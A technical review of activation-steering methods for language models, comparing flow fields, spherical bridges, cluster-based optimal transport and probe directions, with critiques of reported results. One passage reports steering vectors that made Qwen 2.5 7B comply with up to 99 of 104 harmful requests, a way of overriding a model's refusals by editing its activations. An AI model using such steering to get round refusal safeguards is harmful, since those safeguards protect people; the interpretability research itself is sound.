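In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied the direction and length of activations separately for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only an activation's direction were about as accurate as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length were close to chance.

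Steering doesn't necessarily need to preserve an activation's length. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a steering vector in the ordinary way and then rescaled the result to the activation's original length, behaviour and perplexity hardly changed. This is the cleanest test of whether length matters, because the steered activations have exactly the same direction with and without rescaling.

They also fixed γ, the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector, and changed only the activation's length. At γ = 0.3, perplexity on ordinary text was 1.7 times its unsteered level, whether the activation kept its length or became 20% longer. At γ = 0.7, perplexity was 152 times the unsteered level when the length was kept and 84 times when it was 20% longer. Strictly preserving length is therefore worse for strong steering, but the text is ruined either way. Adding a steering vector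 lengthens activations as a side effect. An activation that starts perpendicular to the vector is 1/√(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.4 times as long by the time it reaches γ = 0.7.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that lengthening an activation helps by giving it more room for other information. This seems unlikely, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction, and the next block rescales it anyway. Lengthening more likely helps because the outputs that later blocks add then turn the activation less, which would be useful if those blocks respond badly to the steered direction.

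Another of their experiments shows that fixing an activation's length does not ensure that it stays natural. They kept both the length and γ the same but turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11°. Perplexity rose by a further 22%, and by up to 43% when the turn was along directions in which activations vary a lot. Fixing the length removes only one of 4,096 degrees of freedom, whereas Xu, Xu and Wu found that personas vary locally in 15 to 23 dimensions, so almost every point on the sphere is still unnatural. Activations also had constant length on the circles that Finlayson and colleagues used to map basins, and those circles crossed sharp barriers.

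Natural activations don't always have similar lengths. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of their length was 6% to 9% of the mean in six of the models but 53% in Gemma 2 9B.

However, in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), rotation worked better than a matched additive update on harmful prompts, and both methods left activations for harmless prompts mostly unchanged.

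### Flow-based steering

A flow follows a velocity field, which assigns a direction and a speed to every point in activation space. The usual aim is to carry a source distribution, such as activations for false answers, to a target distribution, such as activations for true ones. With N steps over a total time T, the update is

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c),

where v is the velocity field and c is the concept. The direction can change at each step, so the path can curve. If v is the same everywhere, the steps add up to an ordinary steering vector with multiplier T.

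In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained such a field, called FLAS, on about 16,000 concepts. It is a single transformer block that takes a written description of the concept as input, so it can steer towards concepts it wasn't trained on. However, they trained it to make the language model produce example responses, not to match a target distribution of activations, so the objective doesn't directly reward staying near natural activations.

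They evaluated FLAS on AxBench, where a judge model scores concept expression, instruction following and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table shows results for concepts left out of training.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description | 0.608 | 0.934 |
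| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

A difference-of-means vector, which needs examples of each concept, scored only 0.178 and 0.322 on concepts from the training set. FLAS's lead over prompting on the 9B model is probably too small to mean much. Jin and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and drew their own 100 test concepts, because AxBench hasn't published its list. On the 2B model, the 95% confidence interval for FLAS's score alone was about 0.09 wide.

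Added capacity could explain much of the improvement over steering vectors. FLAS has 98 million trained parameters on the 2B model and 255 million on the 9B model, while a steering vector has a few thousand numbers. FLAS's performance also depends heavily on how many concepts it is trained on. Versions trained on 1,900 concepts or fewer did worse than prompting on the 2B model, and the score was still rising at 16,000 concepts.

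The number of steps is more relevant to curvature. On the 2B model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten. A single straight step, chosen for each activation, was enough to beat prompting. Taking three steps improved the score, but it also runs the block three times, which makes the network deeper. Jin and colleagues added blocks only to the three-step version, where they made no difference. Testing a one-step network with three blocks would show whether the gain comes from the path or the extra computation.

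The learned paths bend. In the ten-step version, the later steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps. Paths for different concepts started in a shared direction and then separated. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved interventions, but the training may explain part of this pattern. They penalized similar velocities between concepts only at the last step, which encourages paths to separate late.

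FLAS still has a trade-off between concept score and fluency. At T = 4 on the 2B model, twice the longest time used in training, the concept score rose to 1.33 but fluency was only 0.85 out of 2. On the 9B model, fluency and instruction following remained good. The evaluation focuses on AxBench, which doesn't test knowledge or reasoning.

### A conditional bridge on the sphere

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, transport activations from one distribution to another while keeping their length fixed. Their method, COBRAS, starts from a Schrödinger bridge, which is the random motion on the sphere closest to pure diffusion among those that begin with the distribution of undesired activations and end with that of desired ones. They estimate the bridge from examples without training a neural network. The resulting field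 pulls an activation towards desired examples and pushes it away from undesired ones, and COBRAS moves the activation along this field in ten short arcs.

In the limit where the bridge has no preference for pairing nearby examples, the field points in the direction in which log(p₊/p₋) rises fastest. Here p₊ and p₋ are the estimated densities of desired and undesired activations. Dalili and colleagues show that ordinary addition follows the same rule in flat space if both densities are Gaussian, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the identity matrix as covariance:

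∇ log(p₊/p₋) = −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋.

The activation h cancels, leaving the difference of means. If the Gaussians share some other covariance Σ, the result is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which is also a fixed vector but usually points in a different direction. If their covariances differ, h no longer cancels and the best direction depends on the input, even though nothing is curved.

Moving activations to increase this ratio doesn't keep them natural. In the Gaussian case, the ratio keeps rising far beyond μ₊, where desired activations are also rare. The exact bridge ends at the desired distribution, but COBRAS approximates the field and sets the distance by separate rules, so it isn't guaranteed to end there.

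The first four rows of the table below show the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative. The rest show perplexity when steering against toxic text.

| | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative, unsteered | 29.1% | 36.9% | 43.0% | 64.8% |
| Addition | 37.9% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 67.7% |
| Spherical Steering | 37.7% | 60.8% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
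| COBRAS | 40.3% | 66.4% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Perplexity, unsteered | 15.4 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| Addition | 75.6 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 28.2 |
| Spherical Steering | 21.5 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 68.5 |
| COBRAS | 15.3 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |

COBRAS was the most truthful and informative on all four models. Spherical Steering beat addition only on Llama, and it had higher perplexity than addition on three models. On Mistral and Llama it also removed more toxicity, so some of the added perplexity may come from its stronger effect, but on Qwen it had higher perplexity and removed less toxicity.

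### What protects general ability

Dalili and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B toward truthfulness while it answered unrelated questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gate in this table weakens steering when a prompt is far from the undesired examples.

| | Truthful and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
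| Addition | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Addition, gated | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| Spherical Steering, gated | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, ungated | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS, gated | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |

Both rotation methods nearly eliminated the model's ability to do arithmetic, even though they preserved the length of every activation. The gate restored this ability for all three methods, including plain addition, largely by switching the steering off. COBRAS has its own gate, which at one setting cut steering to 7% of full strength on GSM8K and to zero on MMLU. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts also had a different format from the TruthfulQA prompts, which made them easier to recognise.

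With the same gate, COBRAS still scored 5 points higher than addition on truthfulness. The bridge seems to contribute little to this lead. Giving all examples equal weight lowered the score only from 63.6% to 62.9%, and replacing spherical distances with straight-line ones lowered it to 61.5%. The change in distances also cut GSM8K accuracy to 15.1%, but it altered COBRAS's gate too, which then let more steering through. Adjusting how far each activation moves mattered much more than measuring distances on a sphere. When Dalili and colleagues removed the rule that steers less if an activation already points the right way, the score fell to 50.4%, even after they shortened the steps to keep their average length the same.

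## Moving between clusters and within local tangent spaces

Dalili and colleagues recompute the steering direction at each of COBRAS's short steps, but every step stays on a sphere whose shape doesn't depend on the data. A more direct way to follow a curved set is to estimate its tangent space near the current activation and step within that space. If the activations form separate clusters, there may be no curve to follow, but each activation can be shifted from its cluster to a suitable target cluster. Several groups have tested cluster methods on language models, while tangent steering remains mostly untested.

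### Stepping within a tangent space

Suppose an experimenter has stored many natural activations and wants to push an activation h along a steering vector v. The procedure is:

1. Find the stored activations nearest to h.
2. Run principal component analysis on these neighbours and keep the few directions in which they vary most, as the columns of a matrix U. These directions span an estimate of the tangent space.
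3. Project the steering vector onto that space, which gives UUᵀv.
4. Take a short step, h ← h + s·UUᵀv, and start again from the new point.

Straight steps slowly drift off a curve, so a practical version would also pull h back towards its neighbours from time to time.

On a circle of weekdays with Monday at 0°, the vector v from Monday to Thursday points at 167°. At Monday, its component along the tangent is only 22% of its length, but repeatedly projecting v onto the local tangent and stepping that way moves the activation past Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. It stops at 167°, a quarter of the way from Thursday to Friday, where v is perpendicular to the circle. An activation that starts at Saturday moves backwards through Friday and stops at the same point. Projection therefore keeps the activation on the circle, but v still moves it to the same point whatever day it starts from.

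Steps must also be short enough for later layers to respond predictably. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a radius within which the response to a step stays nearly linear. This radius can be very small even for a direction that passes the usual tests of meaning. A step can therefore stay close to the manifold and still fail to have the expected effect.

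Finding enough neighbours is probably the biggest obstacle. They must be close enough together that the manifold is nearly flat between them, and there must be enough of them to determine all its directions. In d dimensions, halving the radius of a neighbourhood leaves about one in 2^d of the points. Xu, Xu and Wu found that personas vary locally in at least 15 dimensions. In 15 dimensions, halving the radius while keeping the same number of neighbours takes about 33,000 times as much data.

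No published experiment seems to have run the whole procedure on a language model, but the general tools exist. For example, *Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns local coordinate patches from a cloud of points and approximates movement along the manifold with simple straight updates.

### One flat subspace for overthinking

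The closest published relative of tangent steering uses the same subspace everywhere. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, wanted to stop reasoning models from rechecking their answers over and over. For each model, they collected 500 maths questions on which all five of its responses ran past 16,000 tokens and were full of words like "wait", and 500 on which all five were short and free of such words. The difference between the mean activations gives an overthinking direction r. They project r onto the main principal components of all 1,000 activations, rescale it to length 1, and apply

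h ← h − α(r·h)r

at every layer and token. In the 7B model, ten components hold over 70% of the variance.

A tangent space changes from point to point, so a single global subspace is not one. For example, the two main components of the weekday centroids span the plane of the circle, and the chord from Monday to Thursday already lies in that plane, so projecting it changes nothing. Despite its title, the paper therefore tests steering along a straight line, with a vector projected onto one subspace, rather than along a curve.

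The cleaned vector worked well on four distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average response length and accuracy, with and without steering, on GSM8K and the much harder AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

| Model | GSM8K, tokens | GSM8K, accuracy | AIME, tokens | AIME, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2,035 → 593 | 76.7% → 77.2% | 11,352 → 10,134 | 26.7% → 30.0% |
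| 7B | 1,143 → 440 | 87.5% → 87.6% | 10,784 → 8,457 | 50.0% → 53.3% |
| 8B | 1,217 → 542 | 82.7% → 82.8% | 11,278 → 9,457 | 33.3% → 50.0% |
| 14B | 742 → 438 | 93.2% → 93.6% | 9,986 → 8,132 | 66.7% → 63.3% |

AIME has only 30 questions, so most of the changes in accuracy on it amount to one question. The models also had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and shorter reasoning is more likely to finish within that limit.

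The main comparison leaves out the unprojected vector, so it can't show what the projection adds. In a smaller test on the 7B model, responses stopped getting shorter as the strength of the unprojected vector rose, and grew longer again past α = 1.5, while the projected vector kept shortening them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise outside the subspace, but their own formula suggests there is little. The expected squared length of the noise is the variance outside the subspace times (1/N₁ + 1/N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples in the two groups. With about 100 examples in each group and under 30% of the variance outside the subspace, this is at most 0.6% of the total variance. If the difference between the groups accounts for a tenth of the variance, the squared length of r is 40% of the total, and noise makes up at most 1.5% of that squared length.

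A flaw in the examples may matter more. The long responses stop mid-reasoning at the word "wait", while the short ones include only the prompt, before any reasoning. The vector therefore also contains the difference between those two positions, which is probably large enough to remain after the projection.

Stronger steering shortened the 7B model's responses by 77% on another maths benchmark, but accuracy fell. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that a method can over-correct like this when it pushes activations away from overthinking without giving them a target. A cluster's centroid can serve as that target.

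### Two clusters that need opposite shifts

Suppose the activations without some behaviour form two equal-sized clusters on a line, at −5 and 5, and those with it form two equal-sized clusters at −3 and 3. Steering toward the behaviour then means shifting the cluster at −5 by +2 and the cluster at 5 by −2. Both groups have a mean of 0, so adding the difference of means moves neither cluster.

If the negative clusters on both sides hold 70% of the examples, the means are −2 and −1.2, and the steering vector is +0.8. This vector moves most activations the right way, but not far enough, and moves the other 30% the wrong way. Clusters are therefore another possible cause of the reversals that Tan and colleagues and Braun recorded. Real clusters can need different shifts, as Raval and colleagues found for corrigibility.

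### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into thousands of overlapping Gaussian regions. In their model, a mixture of factor analyzers, an activation in region k has the form

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise,

where μ_k is the region's centroid, the ten columns of W_k are the main directions of variation inside the region, and z is a list of ten coordinates. The columns of W_k resemble a local tangent space that all activations in the region share.

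The model suggests two separate edits. Moving to another region means going part of the way to its centroid,

h ← (1 − α)h + αμ_k,

and moving inside a region means adding a combination of its columns, h ← h + W_k v. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving to one centroid favours names of genres, such as "thriller" and "sitcom". One column of the same region favours "detective" and "spy".

Some information depends on which region an activation is in, and some on its position within that region. Shafran and colleagues tried to change one variable at a time in Gemma 2 2B's computation. Using only centroids, they changed an entity's continent, language or country about as reliably as with both centroids and columns. When they tried to change the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the columns. A method that only moves activations between centroids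 would miss variables like this one.

The steering experiments covered only moves to a centroid. A judge model scored continuations of "I think that" for fluency and for how well they expressed a concept. On Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that of sparse autoencoder vectors. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Centroids also beat difference-of-means vectors in most settings, but scored lower than both a trained steering vector and plain prompting.

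The comparison with autoencoders is imperfect because each method was tested on its own list of concepts. The prompt, "I think that", also favours centroids. Moving halfway to a centroid halves the prompt's contribution to the activation, which matters little when the prompt has so little content. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve steering.

### Matching clusters by optimal transport

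Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, use at most about 15 clusters on each side. Their method, CHaRS, clusters the source activations and the target activations separately, which gives centroids a₁, …, a_K and b₁, …, b_K. It then matches them by optimal transport, a calculation of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. The cost is the squared distance between centroids, and an extra term lets a source cluster split its weight between several targets. If P_ij is the weight that goes from source i to target j, the edit is

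h ← h + α Σ w_ij(h)(b_j − a_i), with w_ij(h) proportional to P_ij exp(−‖h − a_i‖²/2σ²).

The weights w_ij add up to 1, and clusters closer to h get more weight. With one cluster on each side, the edit is the ordinary difference of means.

In the example with opposite shifts, transport pairs −5 with −3 and 5 with 3, because the squared distances sum to 2² + 2² = 8, compared with 8² + 8² = 128 for the other pairing. The method sets the width of the weighting from the median squared distance between h and the source centroids. If σ² equals that median, the weights for an activation at −5 are 0.73 for its own cluster and 0.27 for the other, so it moves by 0.92 instead of 2. A larger α could make up the difference.

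Abdullaev and colleagues compared how well CHaRS and Linear-AcT, which learns one fixed affine map for each layer, reduce toxic text. They used a classifier to count toxic continuations of 1,000 prompts. The table also shows perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU.

| | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 2.93% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
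| Gemma 2 2B, CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 4.80% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 3.43% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS removed more toxicity than Linear-AcT on all three models, but had higher perplexity and slightly lower MMLU scores. The paper's claim that CHaRS does no extra harm to general ability is therefore slightly overstated, and part of the gain may come from stronger steering. Stronger steering is a harder explanation to apply to the results on an image generator. In a study where 44 people compared pairs of images, they preferred CHaRS to Linear-AcT for style in 54% of cyberpunk comparisons and 79% of sketch comparisons, and for fidelity to the caption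 in 60% and 63%, respectively.

Badly matched clusters can work much worse than no clusters. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a single difference of means made the model comply with 95 of 104 harmful test requests. With five clusters, optimal transport raised this to 99, but matching each cluster to its nearest neighbour lowered it to 80, and spreading every source cluster evenly over all targets lowered it to 44. The gain from optimal transport could be partly luck, because it was only four requests and five was the best of the cluster counts tried.

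### IDEEA

*IDEEA* picks a single direction for each input instead of averaging several. It steers only the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, where a linear probe best detects the concept. For each head, it divides the positive and negative activations into two to six clusters each, pairs the clusters one to one, and stores the difference between each pair's centroids as a direction. It chooses the pairing whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity to one another.

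At run time, the nearest-cluster version uses the direction that belongs to the centroid closest to the current activation. The min-perp version uses the stored direction, from any cluster, that has the smallest component perpendicular to the activation. This is meant to change the activation's direction as little as possible.

The pairing rule does not suit the problem well. In the example with opposite shifts, both possible pairings give exactly opposite directions, so the rule does not determine which to use. It also ranks pairings with similar shifts higher, and the more similar the shifts are, the less there is to gain from an input-dependent method.

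The table gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative. SEA is a competing method that replaces each activation with the sum of two fixed projections.

| | Unsteered | One vector per head | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
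| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

On average, min-perp improved on the unsteered model by 34%, nearest-cluster by 28%, SEA by 17% and one vector per head by 16%. But min-perp's lead over SEA depends on Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled a very low score. Without that model, the average gain is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA, which uses no clusters.

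The cluster explanation also doesn't easily account for min-perp doing better than nearest-cluster. If each cluster needs its own shift, nearest-cluster should do better. The gain may come from having several directions to choose from, or from disturbing the activation less.

The paper suggests that a fixed vector makes models refuse, and refusals count as truthful but uninformative. In Llama 2 7B, one vector per head did raise the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, but refusals fell from 37% to 31%. A fixed vector at a single layer reduced refusals to 15%, so avoiding them doesn't require clusters. The results were more favourable on other tasks with Llama 3 8B. Nearest-cluster steering raised the share of safe responses to malicious prompts from 74% to 85%, compared with 79% for one vector per head, although a sparse-autoencoder vector reached 92%.

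### When no path stays near the data

A geodesic on the activation manifold can join two points only if the manifold connects them. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether the vectors that models store for their input tokens form a smooth manifold. On a d-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within distance r of a given token grows roughly as r^d. A plot of the logarithm of this count against log r is then a line with slope d, and a sudden change of slope at a small radius points to a sharp bend or an irregularity.

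Robinson and colleagues found significant irregularities around 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 40 of Mistral 7B's 32,016, and similar numbers in two other models. These are small shares, but passing the test is not evidence that the space around a token is a manifold. Estimated dimension also varied widely. In Mistral, it was below 9 for a quarter of the tokens and above 220 for another quarter. They add that earlier work found isolated tokens in most models, which would make the space disconnected, with no geodesic connecting those tokens to the rest.

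Steering usually acts on later activations, which also depend on context. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold, citing estimates of their dimension. But a low-dimensional set can still have gaps, as two separate discs do. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) instead describes language-model embeddings as forming pieces whose dimension depends on the text's subject and predictability. The best evidence for fully separate pieces comes from images. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites a study in which different classes of image seemed to occupy disconnected regions of different dimension.

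*Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (2026) covers a dataset with local patches and travels between them through their overlaps. If no chain of overlapping patches joins two points, the only option is to jump. A density metric can still find a shortest path, but it only determines where that path crosses the gap. Intermediate steering strengths then produce activations that don't occur naturally. The jump works if it lands in the target's region or close enough for later layers to finish the move, as the basins found by Finlayson and colleagues suggest. Even where two pieces of the data touch, their dimensions can differ, and a step along one of 20 local directions may have no equivalent in a piece that has only five.

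Successful steering with clusters doesn't prove that such gaps exist. The k-means algorithm will divide even a single smooth curve into any chosen number of clusters, with centroids spaced along it. Shifting between those centroids would then roughly follow the curve.

### Data and wrong assignments

Adding clusters leaves fewer examples for estimating each centroid. CHaRS learned its clusters from 416 harmful prompts, or about 83 per cluster with five clusters and 28 with fifteen. Braun's vectors needed about 100 pairs to stabilize, so the smaller clusters probably have noisy centroids. Giving each CHaRS cluster its own spread along each coordinate did not improve results, possibly for the same reason. Shafran and colleagues avoided the shortage by training on 100 million activations, or about 3,000 for each of 32,000 regions. The resulting map for Llama contains about 1.4 billion numbers,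 compared with 4,096 for a steering vector.

Assigning an activation to the wrong cluster can be worse than not steering it. In the example with opposite shifts, an activation at −5 that gets the other cluster's shift ends at −7, twice as far from its target as it started. If error is measured as squared distance from the target, choosing a single cluster beats not steering only when the choice is right more than three-quarters of the time. CHaRS's averaging limits the damage from a wrong assignment, but it also weakens correct shifts and doesn't move an activation that lies halfway between the clusters.

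Steering by cluster is likely to go wrong when the largest differences between activations have little to do with the behaviour, because clustering might then sort prompts by topic or format even if all topics need the same shift. Steering several layers adds another source of error, because an edit at an early layer changes the activations that later layers receive. IDEEA fits its clusters to unedited activations, so it may pick the wrong cluster at later heads. In the toxicity experiments, CHaRS recomputed its clusters at each layer after steering the earlier layers.

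Assigning inputs to clusters at random, like swapping Curveball's displacements between prompts, would test whether matching the shift to the input helps at all.

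## Probing curved features

Before a cluster method can choose an edit, it has to determine which region an activation is in. A probe reads this kind of property from an activation. A linear probe, which computes w·h from an activation h, often succeeds even when the feature is curved. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the feature is flat, and w may be a poor direction to steer in.

### Straight cuts through a curve

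If w points along the chord from Monday to Thursday on the circle of weekdays, the probe reads −0.97 for Monday, −0.43 for Tuesday, 0.43 for Wednesday and 0.97 for Thursday. The steps are uneven, but the order is right, so one threshold can split the sequence at any point. The chord therefore works for probing these four days, even though steering along it cuts through the middle of the circle.

The probe's readings stop following the order of the days once the arc is longer than half a circle. It gives Friday 0.78, which puts it between Wednesday and Thursday. Seven linear probes, one for each day, can identify every day even on a closed loop. The probe that points from the centre towards Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. However, no straight line in the plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and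 Friday from the other four days, because the two groups alternate around the circle.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that linear probes succeed because the parts of a transformer pass information to one another through linear maps. A feature that the model decodes this way must occupy a linear subspace. The circle of weekdays meets that condition because it lies in a plane.

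### A field of probes

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, turn the idea of one probe per value into a general method, linear field probing. Instead of a single vector w, they use a vector Ψ(μ) for every value μ of the feature, and the reading for that value is

f(h, μ) = h·Ψ(μ).

The shape Ψ traces out provably determines which functions of μ the readings can form. For example, if Ψ(μ) is a unit vector at angle μ in the weekday plane, the readings for any activation form a single cosine wave around the week. The readings therefore can't represent "Monday or Thursday, but nothing in between". The average of the Monday and Thursday activations has its highest reading between Tuesday and Wednesday.

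Sarfati and colleagues applied the method to lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. At each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, they trained one classifier to tell apart nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and treated its nine weight vectors as samples of Ψ. They then checked four properties:

- **Separability.** Test accuracy was 0.87 after the first layer and 0.99 after the last, where guessing would give 0.11.
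- **Continuity.** The cosine similarity between two probe vectors changed smoothly with the means they stood for.
- **Interpolation.** A vector for 350 built from those for 300 and 400 resembled the trained one.
- **Local transfer.** A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs farther along the curve.

Continuity and interpolation make the probes a field, since separability alone would also hold for unordered classes such as cats and dogs. An independent reproduction on LessWrong, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* (2026), confirmed continuity and interpolation qualitatively. But its interpolated vectors matched the trained ones much less closely than in the original paper, even with the released code.

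A straight line can also produce the local transfer that Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature. Suppose a probe reads the mean directly, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 25, and has its threshold at 325. Its accuracy is 84% on 300 against 350. It drops to 58% on 350 against 400, where the probe classifies nearly everything as high, and to 50% on 400 against 450. The AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, is a better measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. In this example it would be the same for every pair.

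The shape of Ψ also depends on how one trains the probes. Sarfati and colleagues found that the probe vectors occupied more dimensions in later layers, then fewer in the last. In the reproduction, this final drop disappeared with a different optimiser, and the vectors occupied few dimensions at every layer. One likely reason is that weights in directions where activations hardly vary have little effect on the probes' outputs, so the data barely constrain them.

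### Why reading and steering directions differ

The geometry of the probes can differ from the geometry of the activations. Sarfati and colleagues illustrate this with a helicoid, the surface of a spiral ramp. If the classes depend only on position along one straight axis, parallel planes separate them and all the probes point the same way, however much the surface twists.

On the weekday circle, the probe for Wednesday points outwards from the centre, at right angles to the direction towards Thursday, which runs along the tangent. Adding the Wednesday probe to a Wednesday activation therefore only makes the activation longer. Subtracting the Wednesday probe from the Thursday probe gives a direction along the circle, and Sarfati and colleagues used such differences when they steered with probes.

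Reading and steering directions can differ even when nothing is curved. Let v be the difference between two class centroids and Σ the covariance of the activations within each class. If both classes are Gaussian with this covariance, the best probe is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹v.

Suppose v = (1, 0) and that within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes but shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting it therefore cancels noise, which raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.95.

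w is a worse steering direction than v. Natural activations vary mainly along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, and w cuts across it. Moving along w until the first coordinate changes by 1 ends about 2.1 standard deviations from the target centroid, accounting for the correlation, whereas adding v lands on the centroid. A probe is more accurate when it gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, but moving along those directions leaves the natural set fastest. Multiplying w by Σ gives a multiple of v.

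This is a statistical reason for the mismatch. Park and colleagues argue for a second reason, that a probe and an activation are different kinds of object, and this led them to dual steering.

### The best probe against the best push

Sadeghi and Becker measured the difference in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They built a series of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v,

which approaches v as λ grows and moves towards the covariance-adjusted probe as λ shrinks. They tried each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, for truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews. To keep the comparison fair, they set each push to the strength that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

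In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were. Across ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 cases, although the rule set in advance would also have counted a tie as support. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the plain difference of means, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

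Probes and steering vectors also transferred differently between models. The researchers carried both from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had fixed beforehand.

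The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in three models that take text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, emotion probes trained on audio and images worked best on text at the last of 28 layers. Steering at that layer raised the judged probability of joy by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction, while steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

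The paper's headline ratio of about 26 compares one layer with four, so it isn't a fair test of where to steer. Layer 18, a single earlier layer, gave 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The pattern across all three models is more persuasive, with the best steering layer between 48% and 74% of the way through the model and the best probing layer anywhere from 29% to 100%.

Sometimes no available direction steers well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven directions for making a model's answers correct, including a probe's weights, the difference of means and three trained adapters. None consistently improved success on held-out questions. The tests were small, and because the difference of means also failed, they aren't evidence that probes are especially bad at steering. There may be no direction that makes the answers correct.

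### Linear world models and kernel machines

A more basic question is what a successful probe reveals about a representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, contrast two possibilities. In a linear world model, the activation is mostly a linear function of the variables of interest z:

h = Wz + b + ε,

where the remainder ε has little variance. In a kernel machine, the network computes a huge number of non-linear features of its input, and z happens to be a weighted sum of them while accounting for little of their variance. With enough features, even random ones, almost any smooth quantity becomes linearly readable, so high probe accuracy is compatible with both.

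The main test reverses the usual probe by predicting the activation from z, and measures the share of variance explained, called the reverse R². In a simulation with two variables, a forward probe could predict them almost perfectly from the activations of a random network about 100 units wide. But even at a width of 1,024, the random network's reverse R² was about 0.2. A trained network of that width reached 0.78, or 0.99 when the training also penalised large weights. The trained network with the penalty represented the variables on a flat plane, whereas the random one represented them on a saddle-shaped surface.

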